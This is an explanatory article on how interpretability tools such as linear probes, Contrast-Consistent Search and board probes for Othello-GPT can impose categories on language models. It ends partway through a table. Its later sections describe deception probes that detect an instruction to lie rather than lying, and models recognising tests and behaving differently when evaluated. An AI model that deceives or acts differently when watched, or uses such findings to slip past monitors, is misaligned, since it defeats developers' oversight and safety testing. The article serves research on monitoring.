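# Measurement artifacts in interpretability: how tools impose categories on language models

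## How a measuring tool can add a category that the model does not use

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text through many multiplications and additions, and the intermediate results are unlabeled lists of numbers. Researchers build tools that convert those numbers into something a person can read. One tool returns "true" or "false", another a ranked list of words, and another a sentence of description. Someone chose those words, or the set the tool draws them from, before the measurement began.

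A tool with two possible outputs will return one of them whatever happens inside the model, so a clean split in its readings may come from the model or from the tool. A measurement artifact is a distinction in a tool's output that comes from the tool, its prompts or its labels rather than from the model's organisation. The readings behind an artifact can be accurate and easy to repeat, but the researcher makes a mistake in concluding that the model separates two kinds of case because the tool does.

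### What the tools read

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes the vector at a token position as input and adds its result to it. After ten layers, the vector is the starting vector plus the results of all ten layers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as the channel through which the model's components exchange information. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

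After the last layer, the model turns its final vector back into text using a matrix called the unembedding, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by the final vector, number by number, and adds up the products. This sum, called a dot product, is the token's score. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

Dot products also explain what researchers mean by a direction. If a model stores some quantity by adding a larger or smaller multiple of a fixed vector d to the residual stream, a dot product with d recovers the quantity, provided that the rest of the activation is orthogonal to d. Many concepts seem to behave roughly like this, though Barez and colleagues list enough counterexamples that they treat the idea as a useful approximation, not a law.

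A linear probe is a small classifier used to find a direction in a language model's activations that separates two classes. The researcher collects activations from texts whose labels she already knows, for instance statements she has marked true or false. She adjusts a vector w and a number b until w·h + b is positive for the activations h of one class and negative for those of the other, then tests the probe on activations she left out of the training. The language model does not change, and the label comes entirely from her. Researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier can compute the label from related information. For the same reason, some compare a probe's score with its score on random labels.

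### Four claims behind one score

A probe that labels 95 per cent of new sentences correctly invites the remark that the model "represents" truth, or grammar, or danger. The remark can mean four different things:

- A researcher can predict the label from the activations.
- The activations form groups along the label, with a gap where one group ends and the next begins.
- The model's later computation uses the distinction.
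- The distinction survives a change of tool or wording.

The score is direct evidence for only one item on the list, predictability, but people have long treated it as evidence for more. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that people have taken a good score as a sign of a representation's quality, of how readable its information is, or of how easy that information is to extract.

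A probe may be able to predict a label that the model does not use, for several ordinary reasons. In controlled tests on synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could extract a property with high accuracy even when the model's task did not require it. Layers add to the residual stream, so information from early processing can stay there. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes in its summary of the probing literature that the residual stream also holds much information that never appears in the next-token prediction. The probe may also be detecting something else that correlates with the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which can get the category right by learning to identify the word, even if the activation contains no grammatical information.

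Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a model's refusal of harmful requests to show which claims each kind of evidence supports. If a classifier can predict from some layer whether the model will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activation changes the refusal rate, she can say that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism.

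### An evenly spread quantity

An example small enough to check by hand shows the difference between these claims. Suppose a model stores a quantity x, such as brightness or distance, whose values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The activation is h = x·d + r, where d is a unit vector and r is the rest of the activation, which is orthogonal to d. A researcher labels values above 0.5 "high" and the rest "low".

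She trains a linear probe, which learns w = d and b = −0.5. The probe's output is then x − 0.5, which is positive exactly when x is "high", so it scores 100 per cent. When she moves the cut to 0.3, only b changes, to −0.3, and the probe again scores 100 per cent. A cut at 0.62 or anywhere else gives the same score. The perfect score therefore shows that x can be read along d, but not that the model has two classes, still less that the border between them lies at 0.5.

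Other summaries of the same data mislead in the same way. The "high" values average 0.75 and the "low" values average 0.25, so a chart of the two averages shows two well-separated points. But 0.49 and 0.51 are as close together as 0.69 and 0.71. Detecting separate groups requires comparing the distance across the supposed border with equal steps elsewhere, and here the distances match.

Measuring the layer that stores x cannot show whether the model uses the high/low distinction. Imagine two models that store x identically. In one, the output rises steadily with x. In the other, a later layer switches the output abruptly when x passes 0.5. Only the second model uses a high/low distinction, but any probe or distance measurement at the earlier layer would give the same result for both. An experiment that changes x by a large amount could also miss the difference, because a push along d from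 0.3 to 0.7 changes the output in both models. The researcher would have to push in small steps and check whether the output jumps.

### Gaps in how models store numbers

Something close to this example occurs in real models. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) put the numbers from 4 to 20 into ordinary sentences, ran them through six open models, and measured the distances between the resulting activations. The step from 9 to 10 was between 1.42 and 2.29 times as long as the average step elsewhere, depending on the model. At 15, where the number of digits does not change, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07. There was a similar break at 100 and very little at 150. Cacioli also tested temperatures from −20 to 100 °C, with a border between "cold" and "hot" at about 22 °C. In every model, a description of the activations with an extra gap at that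 border fitted worse than one without it. "Hot" is an ordinary English category, and a probe for it might well score highly on those activations even though they have no visible break at the border.

Cacioli also trained a linear probe to tell numbers below 10 from the rest in one of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The probe scored 1.00 at every layer of interest, but this adds little to the evidence for a real gap, which comes mainly from the distances. The training set consisted of seventeen averaged activations, one per number, in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of so few points.

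Cacioli also asked the models to sort numbers into two classes, using three different phrasings. Only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put the border in nearly the same place each time. For two other models, the border moved by more than two steps depending on the phrasing, and the rest showed no border. Some movement is to be expected, because one phrasing asked for "small" against "large", which is arguably a different question from "one digit" against "two digits". The gap in the activations was more stable. It appeared in all six models and remained when Cacioli used a different measure of distance. Barez and colleagues include stability across paraphrases, random seeds and tool settings among the five criteria they propose for judging any interpretability result.

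### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

To test whether a model uses a category, researchers change an activation during a run and observe how the output changes. This is called a causal intervention. Cacioli did this in Llama by pushing activations along the probe's direction while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. At layer 5, the model's margin between the two answers, typically about 8 points, shifted by 0.62. At layer 16, where the gap between one-digit and two-digit numbers is much clearer, the margin shifted by only 0.018.

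*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions a truth probe picks out in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with those that affect the model's answers. The study broke the model's activations down into a large set of learned directions. It ranked them once by how closely they align with the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. Only twelve directions were in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing shared directions flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for directions that ranked high only for the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. Some of that difference follows from the design, because the shared directions were chosen partly for their influence on the answer, and the study tested only one probe on one model. Still, the result shows that a probe's weights can be a poor guide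 to what the model relies on.

A null result can also mislead. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could read many task variables from its activations, and deleting the probes' directions did about as much damage as deleting random ones. This does not show that the network ignores those variables, as Jiang (2026) explains in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose the model writes the same yes/no fact y into both coordinates of an activation, giving (y, y), and a probe reads the first. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and the old probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate without loss. If the later layers read y from the second coordinate too, the output does not change, however much the model depends on y.

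Jiang found this pattern in practice. In small models trained on tasks such as counting bracket depth, a freshly trained probe recovered its original accuracy after the deletion in every case he checked. He then removed directions one by one until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models then lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. Most of the models' performance on the task had depended on representations that had looked unused. The method covers only information that a linear probe can read, and the models are small, but the two-coordinate example is enough to show that "the model does not use it" does not follow from "nothing happened".

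### Where the extra category comes from

A tool can add a category in four ways. A tool with a fixed output vocabulary describes every activation with an entry from that vocabulary, even when no entry fits. A tool that must choose between labels assigns one to every case, so a classifier for "happy" and "sad" will give one of those labels to a sentence about tax law. A decoder that writes descriptions in ordinary language is more likely to produce some descriptions than others because of its training, so it can produce a plausible description that depends little on the activation. A tool whose unit of analysis differs from the model's, such as one that analyzes single tokens where the model works with a phrase, can split one thing into two or merge two things into one.

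Joshi and colleagues see an older version of the problem in topic modelling, a statistical method that sorts documents into clusters. People imposed meaning on arbitrary clusters by naming them.

### Real distinctions mistaken for artifacts

A researcher who wants to know whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones has to build a tool that tests for that distinction, and this alone is no reason to doubt the result. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but a magnet reveals a difference that was already there.

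The number study shows that a tool with a built-in category can be trusted if it is able to return a negative result. Cacioli's analysis compared the activations with a template that adds extra distance between numbers on opposite sides of a chosen point. When the chosen point was 15, the template fitted worse than plain distance in all six models, so the method does not find a boundary at every point tested.

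Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue more generally, in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, that linear probes find real structure. The unembedding only multiplies and adds, as do the parts of a layer that carry information between token positions. They argue that any information passing through these steps must lie along directions that stay the same across contexts. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the unembedding with a nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent. The activations contained the information, but not in a form that a linear probe could read. In the runs where the model happened to arrange its numbers in a circle, the linear probe also succeeded.

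The argument applies only to features that a linear readout can recover. In the example of the evenly spread quantity, a linear readout recovers x, which takes every value between 0 and 1. It cannot return the two-valued label "high", because the model has stored nothing that takes only two values. The architecture therefore gives a reason to believe in the direction d but not in the cut at 0.5.

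## Othello boards: black and white, or mine and yours

A probe's failure can also mislead researchers. The best-known case involves Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change squares far from the new disc, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

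Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules, the disc colours or a picture of the board. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start full). The model has eight layers, activations of 512 numbers and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), 25.3 million parameters. A program generated the 20 million training games by picking each move at random from the legal ones, so the model could learn which moves are legal but not which are good.

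On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorising games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and so a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

### The first probes

Legal moves depend on the position of every disc, so the model may have learned to work out the state of the board. To find out, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to label it black, white or empty. A linear probe computes one dot product per label and picks the label with the highest score.

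The linear probes' error rate was at least 20 per cent at every layer, and on an untrained network it was only a few points higher, at 27 to 29 per cent. Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer. This barely helped on the untrained network, but on the trained model the error rate fell to 1.7 per cent after the seventh layer. They concluded that the model represented the board, and that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

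They also tested whether the model used this information. They adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matched a board with one disc changed, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on that altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Later work has not overturned this result, but it has revised the claim about nonlinearity.

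That claim mattered beyond Othello because many interpretability tools look for directions. A board stored in some other form would be a clear example of something important that they miss.

### Changing the labels

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes how he came to doubt the labels after noticing that some neurons, the individual units inside a layer, were active on every other move. One of them seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 white. Black usually moves on odd turns and white on even ones, so the neuron was responding to the same pattern each time, with E2 belonging to the player about to move and D1 to the opponent.

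Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, retrained the linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Changing only the labels raised the probes' accuracy on the same model from a peak of 75.0 per cent to 99.6 per cent. The nonlinear probe had peaked at 98.7 per cent with the original labels.

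### Why black and white failed

Consider a square with a disc on it. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let c be the disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white. Then c = m·p:

| Disc belongs to | About to move | m | p | c = m·p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mover | black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
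| opponent | black | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| mover | white | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| opponent | white | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose that m and p are independent and that each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Since c = m·p and m² = 1, the average of c·m is the average of p, which is zero. Likewise, the average of c·p is the average of m, also zero. Colour is therefore uncorrelated with each of the two quantities that determine it, and with every weighted sum of them.

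Now suppose that the activation stores m and p along two directions. A linear probe can compute a·m + b·p + k and output "black" when the result is positive. To get both black rows right, it needs a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, and adding these gives k > 0. To get both white rows right, it needs −a + b + k < 0 and a − b + k < 0, which gives k < 0, so no choice of weights gets all four rows right. A probe could get three right, but standard training does not produce such a probe because, by symmetry, the loss is lowest when a and b are both zero.

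This also accounts for the size of the error. Li and colleagues note that always answering "empty" is wrong 47 per cent of the time, so about 47 per cent of the squares they tested held a disc. A probe that detects discs perfectly but guesses their colour at random is wrong on half of those, or 23.5 per cent of all squares. Their linear probes were wrong on 20.4 to 23.1 per cent. Detecting colour therefore contributed hardly anything to their score of nearly 80 per cent, most of which came from detecting discs. A small advantage over random guessing is expected because real games are not perfectly balanced. For instance, the player about to move has just lost discs to the opponent, so m is probably −1 more often than +1, and p then carries a little information about colour.

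A probe with a hidden layer of just two units can recover the colour. One unit computes m + p and the other −m − p, with negative results set to zero, as is usual in such networks. The two outputs add up to 2 when m and p are equal, which means black, and to 0 when they differ, which means white. Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probe had learned something like this, combining "I am playing white" with "this square has my colour". If so, the probe was doing the multiplication, and Li and colleagues attributed to the model a nonlinearity that came from their choice of label.

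A representation is linear only with respect to a particular quantity. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but is linear in squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation. They describe the Othello case as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions".

### Separate probes for odd and even moves

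Researchers can find the linear structure without guessing the right label by holding p fixed. If p = +1, then c = m, and if p = −1, then c = −m. In both cases colour becomes linearly readable, because the sign relating c to m no longer changes. This is a simple case of a context-conditioned probe, which researchers train or score with the surrounding context fixed or supplied.

Before the relabelled study, Nanda trained one probe on odd moves only and another on even moves only, keeping the labels black, white and empty. He left out the first and last few moves of each game, where the model behaved strangely. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind of move. The direction that separated black from white in one probe was close to the negative of the direction in the other. When he swapped the black and white labels, the odd-move probe was also accurate on even moves, though less so on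 the corner squares.

Li and colleagues' linear probes did poorly because the direction for "black" reverses with each move. If that direction is w on odd moves and −w on even moves, a single linear probe trained on both has to fit two opposite directions, which average to zero.

Nanda could identify the better label only by comparing his two probes. On odd moves, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a perfect score supports both labels equally. Between odd and even moves, the direction for "black" reverses, while the direction for "mine" stays the same.

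A researcher can also give the probe the context instead of fixing it, and credit the activation only with the improvement it adds. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) applies a related check to four well-known probing studies, including the Othello work, by comparing each probe's score with a baseline computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims hold against this baseline, while the text largely explains others.

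### What editing the board adds

"Mine" and "yours" are human labels too, and a high probe score does not show that the model uses them. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the editing experiment with a much simpler edit, adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" vector to the residual stream at each layer to turn an opponent's disc into the mover's own. The model's predictions then contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.723 without an edit. Li and colleagues' step-by-step adjustment averaged 0.12 errors.

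These numbers show that the directions affect the model's choice of legal moves, but they aren't enough to decide between the two sets of labels. In any single position, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from mine to yours or from yours to mine, which is why edits made through the black-and-white probe worked about as well. The case for "mine" and "yours" is that one fixed vector per square works whichever player is to move, whereas a "black" vector would have to reverse after every turn.

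Other findings also suggest that the model represents discs as "mine" and "yours". Some attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between token positions, attend only to the mover's past moves, and others only to the opponent's. Because the rules are symmetrical, changing the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's, so a model that works with "mine" and "yours" can use the same calculation for both players.

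"Mine" and "yours" are not necessarily the only categories in the model. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could also detect which discs had just flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486, so this label also passes a causal test, though less cleanly.

The form of a probe can also impose structure. The linear probes use a separate direction for each of the three labels on each of the 64 squares, 192 in all, as if "mine on D4" were unrelated to "mine on D5". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe that learns one vector rₛ for each square s and one vector f_c for each of the three contents c. A linear map turns the activation into a matrix B, and the score for content c on square s is rₛᵀ B f_c. This probe reached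 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, while the 192 directions need 98,304. Edits based on it brought the errors close to zero, and its parameters were enough to recover the linear probes' directions. Both kinds of probe are nearly perfect, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them, but the lower parameter count suggests that the separate directions reflect one shared structure.

A linear probe might also have found only one of several copies of the board, a possibility that Jiang's refitted probes revealed in other models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested this after layer 5 by deleting the probe's directions for each square and training a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, which is chance for three equally common classes. At least at that layer, the model seems to have no second copy that a linear probe can detect.

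### The same labels in simpler games

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) offers the most direct check on the new labels. It changes the rules of the game but keeps the architecture, training procedure and "mine/theirs" labels. In one variant, trapped discs no longer flip. Every game then fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a disc's square alone determines its colour.

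In this variant, probes for mine and theirs scored perfectly, even on an untrained network, but edits failed. On a scale where −1 means that the predictions still match the original board and +1 that they match the edited one, the three editing methods scored between −0.97 and −0.93. In standard Othello, all three scored above +0.8. The labels that describe the standard model well are just as readable in a model whose task doesn't require it to represent colour separately from the square.

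However, a failed edit is weaker evidence than it looks. In another variant without flipping, a disc can go next to any disc of the mover's colour, so legal moves still depend on colour. All the editing methods failed there too. One of them, a small network that generates a complete activation from a board, began to work when Brodjian and colleagues trained it on a single step of the game rather than all steps together. Its score rose from −0.03 to +0.86, so averaging over contexts had again hidden an effect that appeared when the context was fixed.

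Whether an edit works also depends on the layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the board directions influence the next move only at certain layers near the middle of the network. In the standard model of Brodjian and colleagues, single-layer edits worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onward. Probes on the original model are at least as accurate in its late layers as in its middle ones, so the best layer for reading the board is not necessarily the best layer for changing it.

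The representation seems to persist across some changes of rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained one transformer on several variants of Othello and found a largely shared board representation. Probes trained on one variant could be used to edit the model's board representation in another.

### How much of the board the model keeps

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, look for a learned board without using board labels. They object that probes can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how a model arranges information overall. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy without using paired examples to find the map, and consider this stronger evidence for a learned board than the probe results.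 The method avoids having to label discs as either black and white or mine and yours. But two models trained on the same move lists could share many kinds of structure, and they could represent the layout of the squares in the same way without representing whose discs are on them.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) disputes that such models learn the full board. In its experiment, a model trained on one million games was trained further to output the true board, but it often recovered only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. The paper's explanation is that the model tends to treat different boards alike if they allow the same next moves.

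This is compatible with an accurate probe for every square. A probe measures what a researcher can read from the activations, while further training shows which distinctions the model readily carries over to a new task. The smaller training set may matter too. The editing experiments cannot settle the question, because the dispute is about discs that have no bearing on the next move. Lee and colleagues discarded edits that left the legal moves unchanged, as did Brodjian and colleagues.

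Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the model doesn't find legal moves from the board alone. From about move 30, it often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, even when only the discs that make each move legal had to be correct. Yet edits to the board worked in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one way to find legal moves. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so early layers might use a rough rule about empty squares and their neighbours, and later layers could then correct the result using the board.

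## Truth probes that follow the wording of the prompt

In Othello, a program can work out the contents of every square, so researchers always have correct labels. Labels for truth are harder to get, because a researcher can mark a statement true or false only if she knows the answer. Her label then records what she knows, which may differ from what the model has learned. Some researchers have therefore looked for a truth direction without using labels.

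In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). They were concerned that a model might output false text even when its activations contain the right answer, for instance because it learned to imitate people who repeat common misconceptions.

### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

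CCS turns each yes/no question into two texts that differ only in the answer. For the question "Are cats mammals?", x+ ends in "Yes" and x− ends in "No". One of the two texts is true, but the method does not require a label showing which. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records an activation for each, usually at the last token.

The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is the last word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe whose output p(x), a number between 0 and 1, is meant to be the probability that the text x is true. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all questions:

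[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. After training, the probe's answer to a question is the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes". The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever end gave the higher accuracy.

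Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on the correct labels gave 83.7 per cent. The accuracy of CCS also varied less between prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1. In one test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

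### Why any feature can reach zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no feature of the question can satisfy the two conditions in the loss. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy them.

Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the others, and consider a probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The second term is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The loss cannot be negative, so no probe, including one for truth, can have a lower loss than this one.

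For example, suppose that h records whether a question contains a digit:

| Question | Correct answer | h | p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min(0, 1)² = 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 81? | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min(1, 0)² = 0 |

This probe outputs "no" for the first question and "yes" for the second. A truth probe would output "yes" for both, with p(x+) = 1 and p(x−) = 0 each time. Its loss would also be zero, so the loss can't be used to choose between the two probes. Farquhar and colleagues also proved more generally that, for a version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, reversing any probe's outputs on any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged.

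The proof does not show that a linear probe can produce these outputs from a real model's activations. Let s be +1 for a text ending in "Yes" and −1 for one ending in "No", and let b be +1 if the question has the feature and −1 if it does not. The digit probe gives a high output when s·b = +1. Like disc colour in Othello, s·b is a product of two quantities. If the activation stores only s and b, along separate directions, then subtracting the averages removes s and leaves the same b in both texts of a pair. A linear probe would then give both texts the same output, and its loss would stay well above zero. CCS can find an irrelevant feature only if the activations also contain something like the product s·b.

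Storing one such product is obviously useful for a model, because whether a text is true depends on both its last word and the correct answer. It is less obvious that a model would combine the last word with something irrelevant, so an experiment is needed to find out.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They also tested two simpler methods that use no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

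The first experiment used film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of all three methods at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to chance (50 per cent). PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead. The CCS result depended on the seed, and in a substantial number of runs the probe identified the added word 100 per cent of the time. A probe trained on the correct labels still worked, so the activations still contained the review's sentiment. However, PCA and k-means still mostly found the right answer on a task about the topics of short texts, and the instruction-trained model was more resistant to the added words.

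Real prompts don't end this way, so the second experiment used a more natural one. It introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and the CCS result no longer depended much on the seed. The instruction-trained model showed the same pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

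The result does not establish that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Each text gives both her opinion and the final answer as "positive" or "negative", and Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only be detecting whether the two words match. This is the product s·b again, with b as Alice's opinion, and a model could plausibly learn to compute it because words are often repeated in text.

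The third experiment removed this shortcut by never stating Alice's opinion on the test question. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer. These differed from the rest only in their random starting values. CCS did well on other topics, and PCA and k-means were accurate on both kinds of text. The instruction-trained model also scored highly on both, so the evidence here is weaker than in the experiment that stated Alice's opinion.

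Finally, Farquhar and colleagues changed the prompt template. They presented questions about common misconceptions either plainly, after an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid myths, or after the same instruction addressed to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, the plain template gave the lowest accuracy, especially with PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other two models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an instruction to read questions literally should not affect a method that detects knowledge. But such an instruction could also change how the model processes the question, in which case the probe would be detecting a real change.

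CCS withstood the misleading prompts of Burns and colleagues but is easily distracted here because of where the distracting text appears. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of every prompt, so the questions did not divide the prompts into two groups, as "Banana" and "Shed" or Alice's opinions do. Subtracting the averages removes only the difference between the two final words, and as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes, the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge. CCS and PCA also agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict, although PCA does not use the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. The results of CCS therefore seem to depend mostly on the paired texts rather than on its loss.

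Farquhar and colleagues doubt one possible defence, that a model has only a few features that behave like truth, so a researcher could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as knowledge is. Adding more consistency conditions would therefore not exclude those beliefs.

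### Deception probes and the instruction to lie

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity in CCS by supplying labels, as most recent work on detecting deception does. But they then need examples of a model lying, which they usually get by telling it to lie. The examples labeled "deceptive" therefore have different prompts from the honest ones.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar instructed the models, through a system prompt placed before the conversation, to answer factual questions either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods. Kumar measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At their best layer, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.998 on every model.

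However, between 29 and 41 per cent of the "deceptive" answers were correct, because the model failed to lie. The probes scored these just as highly, and on the 27-billion-parameter model the AUC was 1.000 for real lies and 0.998 for failed ones. The probe therefore detects the model's state after an instruction to lie, whether or not it lies. Kumar notes that this state could be an intention to deceive or a trace of the prompt, and the scores cannot distinguish the two.

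The same kind of probe did much worse when Kumar changed the source of the lies to cases where the model's answer contradicted its own estimated belief. On the largest model, the AUC was 0.147, so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. The largest model's probes fell to chance when the model wrote in other styles, such as pirate talk or slang. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on four others. The AUC rose to 0.983 on the largest model and 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter one. This is good evidence that there is a signal other than style, and that the original probes failed because their training data was too narrow. But the deceptive examples in the new styles still came from telling the model to lie, so the test doesn't separate lying from having been told to lie.

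Other results also suggest that probes depend on the prompt. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in probe performance. They think the pairs capture an intent to deceive, and recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters who hold false beliefs. It attributes the differences between the probes mainly to their training data. One of the training sets it describes is designed so that the system prompt alone does not predict the label. The system prompt supplies some information, and the final answer either repeats or contradicts it.

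### Evaluation awareness and the look of a test

The same difficulty affects probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Developers use tests to judge whether a model is safe, and the results are misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The usual probe learns to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, but these differ in many ways besides their purpose. For instance, benchmark questions often have a fixed layout with four lettered answers.

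*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) checked for simple shortcuts. Its selected probe had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. These baselines rule out two explanations for the probe's performance, but they don't test the effect of layout in general.

To separate purpose from layout, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used prompts with all four combinations of the two. For the rarest combination, a language model rewrote ordinary user requests as benchmark questions. She trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and another on all four groups. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

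| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
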